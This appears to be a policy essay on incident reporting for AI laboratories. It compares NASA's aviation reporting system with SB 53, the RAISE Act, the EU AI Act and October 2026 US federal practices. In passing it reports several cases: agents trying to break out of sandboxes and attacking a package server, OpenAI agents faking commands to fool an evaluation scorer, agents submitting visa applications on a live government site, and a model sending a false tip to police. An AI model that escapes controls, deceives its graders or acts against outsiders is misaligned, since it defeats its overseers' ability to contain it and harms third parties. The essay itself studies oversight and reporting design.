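AI laboratories share hazards too. The testing company Irregular had similar accidents with models from four developers, and a warning from any one developer might have protected the others. But developers can only report incidents they have noticed, and Anthropic didn't notice its first cases until July 2026.

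### What happens to a pilot's report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Analysts with aviation experience read each one and may phone the sender for details. They return the strip of the form that carries the sender's name and keep no copy. They also remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without revealing who reported it.

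FAA rules forbid using these reports to punish the people who send them. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot can still avoid a fine or suspension by showing the returned strip as proof of the report. This works only if the pilot filed the report within ten days, broke the rule by accident, and has had no violation on record in the past five years. Even then, the FAA can record the violation. The rules don't protect reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

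NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but the total doesn't show how dangerous flying is. People choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report. Several people may describe the same event. A rise in reports about one airport could mean it has become more dangerous or its pilots have become more candid. The count gives only a minimum for how often something happens.

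AI laboratories could produce better statistics, because their monitors can log attempts automatically and they know how many runs they carried out. But comparisons between laboratories could still mislead. Suppose agents make 1,000 breach attempts at one laboratory, whose monitor catches 95 percent of them, and 3,000 at another, whose monitor catches 20 percent. The first laboratory reports 950 attempts and the second reports 600, so the second looks safer. Each laboratory would have to publish its monitor's measured catch rate along with its count.

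### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that they don't have to tell the public.

The statute lists four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

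On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That judgment is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident but more debatable for the fourth. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that it expressly did. The outside investigators published their evidence of faked commands 16 days after Snow spoke. Still, the agents meant to fool a scorer, and it would be hard to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

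SB 53 does not cover an ordinary blocked attempt that involves no deception, because the attempt causes no harm. The law's definition does not exclude training or internal testing as such. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

New York's RAISE Act probably doesn't require developers to report a blocked attempt. An earlier version of the bill might have covered some near misses, because it required reports even when there was only a potential for serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, though it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of SB 53's 15 days. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the act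 gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable until somebody sets standards for AI incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These are events that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A failed attempt causes none of these harms. The act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so it may not apply to an unreleased model even when harm occurs. The EU's voluntary code of practice mentions near misses only as background that a company should include when it reports a serious incident.

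| Rules | Would a blocked attempt count? | Would training and internal tests count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a higher risk of catastrophe | Yes, apart from tests designed to bring out deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Probably, if the incident is serious enough |
| EU AI Act | No | Uncertain for models not yet on the market |
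| US federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Yes, if it created a foreseeable risk of a control incident | Yes |

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published on September 18, 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, proposes ways to close most of these gaps. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events, including near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and draw up plans to fix whatever failed. Regulators would follow up on those plans.

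GovAI points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules did not then require an outside investigation or make OpenAI share the lessons with other developers. A report that stayed in a regulator's files would not have helped TWA's pilots, who needed someone to pass on United's warning.

### What Washington asked for in October

The US government took its main steps after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents at once and repair any harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and put Emil Michael, a senior defence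 official, in charge of building a reporting system. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so no dedicated law backs the demand.

The next day, the federal agencies for technical standards (NIST), electronic intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government, coordinating with affected outsiders and sharing information publicly. The document also advises laboratories to set severity scores for incidents and near misses, and to build ways to stop an agent quickly when either occurs.

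NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

Under these definitions, a partial breach is normally an incident. A blocked attempt is harder to classify. If the agent was told to stay off the internet, an attack on the firewall arguably compromised a policy even though the firewall held, which would make it an incident. Someone who looked only at the firewall would call it a near miss, or nothing at all if several strong barriers remained. A breakout is neither an incident nor a near miss if the agent was instructed to break out.

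Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies have created channels for sharing near misses as well as incidents. Together, these reports could show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm. Laboratories need to know the latter to decide which attempts they can safely treat as minor.

On November 12 the task force discussed progress on national standards for developers' incident reports (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). On December 3 its leaders and AI companies set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (original report quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). These auditors could read a laboratory's log of failed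 attempts without the laboratory having to publish it.

### Who would be protected

Honest reports can hurt the companies that write them. Hoefer observes that a report of what failed and what engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI faces this risk because it is under investigation by California's attorney general, in addition to the subpoena from Alabama.

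A safe harbour is a legal promise not to penalise a company for information it volunteers in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting one for early, candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability protection too. It also describes a financial incentive in which developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

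The federal government has moved towards a safe harbour, but mainly for companies that are attacked. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the task force recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. A White House memo dated December 7 tells agencies to spend the next year encouraging voluntary reports and looking for ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) describes the memo as concerning threats that companies face. That description would fit Hugging Face well but OpenAI much less clearly, since the threat came from its own agents. Laboratories have so far received a demand to report and a warning about delay, but no comparable promise of protection.

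Aviation's reporting system would also need changes to work for AI laboratories. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous by removing the name, airline and flight number from a report, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone in the field would know which one had reported thousands of agents attacking a package server. A laboratory would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

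The five-year condition doesn't transfer well either. It stops a careless pilot from escaping penalties repeatedly, but a laboratory could have hundreds of failed attempts in a month. A better limit might be to protect the first report of a weakness, then withdraw protection if the same weakness causes trouble after the company has had time to fix it. As in aviation, the protection should not cover harm to outsiders, because a company could then avoid compensating the people it harmed by filing a report.

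Who receives the reports also matters. Pilots distrusted the FAA because it could punish them, and AI companies have similar reasons to be careful with a task force that threatens them. The NIST centre that helped write the October practices is another possible recipient, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. The US doesn't yet have an obvious neutral body to receive reports of AI incidents, like NASA in aviation.

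Individual employees could also be allowed to report, as pilots are. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and an employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover attorney's fees. Those protections help someone who believes the company is doing something dangerous, but they are less suited to an on-call engineer who has no complaint about the company and just wants to tell other laboratories about a strange log entry.

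### Secrets and sheer numbers

A report about a failed attempt may describe a weakness that still exists elsewhere. If the agent targeted commercial software, other companies probably use the same software. A central collection of unrepaired weaknesses would also attract hackers, including AI agents. OpenAI's July agents had read the published paper about the test they were taking, and future agents could read published incident reports too.

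Security researchers already handle this problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing after a repair is available. OpenAI took the first step when it reported the Artifactory flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. Other laboratories usually need less detail than the maker does. "An agent tried to reach the internet through the package server, and failed" would prompt a competent engineer to check their own server while giving an attacker very little useful information.

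The number of reports is a harder problem. In the earlier example, a monitor with a second check left about 136 confirmed flags per million runs. At that rate, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would produce about 65,000 reports, roughly two-thirds as many as NASA receives from American aviation in a year. More than a third of the 65,000 would be false alarms.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory and voluntary reports, which suggests a way to manage the numbers. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that cyber reporting rules should be tied to particular policy purposes. Warning a possible victim requires speed, whereas learning from routine failures requires consistent records more than it requires speed. One possible arrangement for AI tests is:

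| Event | Who should hear about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt by a known method, with tested barriers left | An outside auditor, who gets a count, the number of runs and the monitor's catch rate | Every three months |
| Blocked attempt by a new method, or with one barrier left or an unknown number | A confidential body that can warn other laboratories | Within ten days |
| Partial breach | The same body, the government, and the maker of any faulty software | Within 72 hours |
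| Action against an outsider | The outsider first, then the government and the public | Immediately |

Reporting for the first two rows could begin as voluntary, with legal protection. Reporting for the last two should be mandatory, because a defeated barrier or an affected outsider is easier to establish than an agent's intention. GovAI's proposal would make near-miss reports mandatory too. That would prevent companies from choosing which failures to share, but it would require a precise definition of a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition even of an AI incident.

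The deadlines would also have to allow for slow detection. In a case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. A 15-day limit that starts at discovery would hardly have shortened the delay, most of which came before discovery. Reports should therefore give the dates of both the event and its discovery.

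### How reporting changes the decision to halt

A badly designed reporting rule could make laboratories less willing to pause a test. In the earlier example, a $200,000 pause was worthwhile if the probability of a $50 million breach was above 0.4 percent. If the laboratory also had to report every pause, at a cost of $300,000 in legal work and bad publicity, each pause would cost $500,000 and the threshold would rise to 1 percent (500,000 / 50,000,000). The laboratory would then let tests continue when the probability of a breach was between 0.4 and 1 percent, where it would previously have paused them.

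If the laboratory has to report the attempt whether or not it pauses the evaluation, it pays the $300,000 either way, and the threshold returns to 0.4 percent. The duty to report should therefore depend on what the agent did, not on how staff responded.

The report should still describe the response. A manager who knows that outsiders may read "staff saw the alert and let the run continue" has a stronger reason to stop, or at least to find a good explanation for continuing. If that sentence would add $50 million in damages after a breach, the threshold for stopping falls to 0.2 percent. OpenAI might have given different advice on June 27 if someone had had to justify it to an outside reader within ten days. Staff might also halt tests just to protect themselves. Freezing single runs would do little harm, but suspending whole evaluations could be expensive.

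Halting is costly, so companies already have a reason to detect fewer attempts, and reporting gives them another. Legal protection could counter this if it were available only to companies that had a working monitor, froze the run promptly and kept the evidence. A quick halt would then help the company in court as well as contain the agent.

Outside reports can also change a laboratory's estimate of the danger. A security team that has seen one failed attempt may reasonably treat it as a fluke, but it should reconsider if it learns that agents at two other companies tried the same route and one escaped. Matias and Zhang note that other developers identified similar incidents of their own only after OpenAI's had caused alarm. Reports of failed attempts could prompt laboratories to look for such incidents earlier, if they have staff with time to do so.
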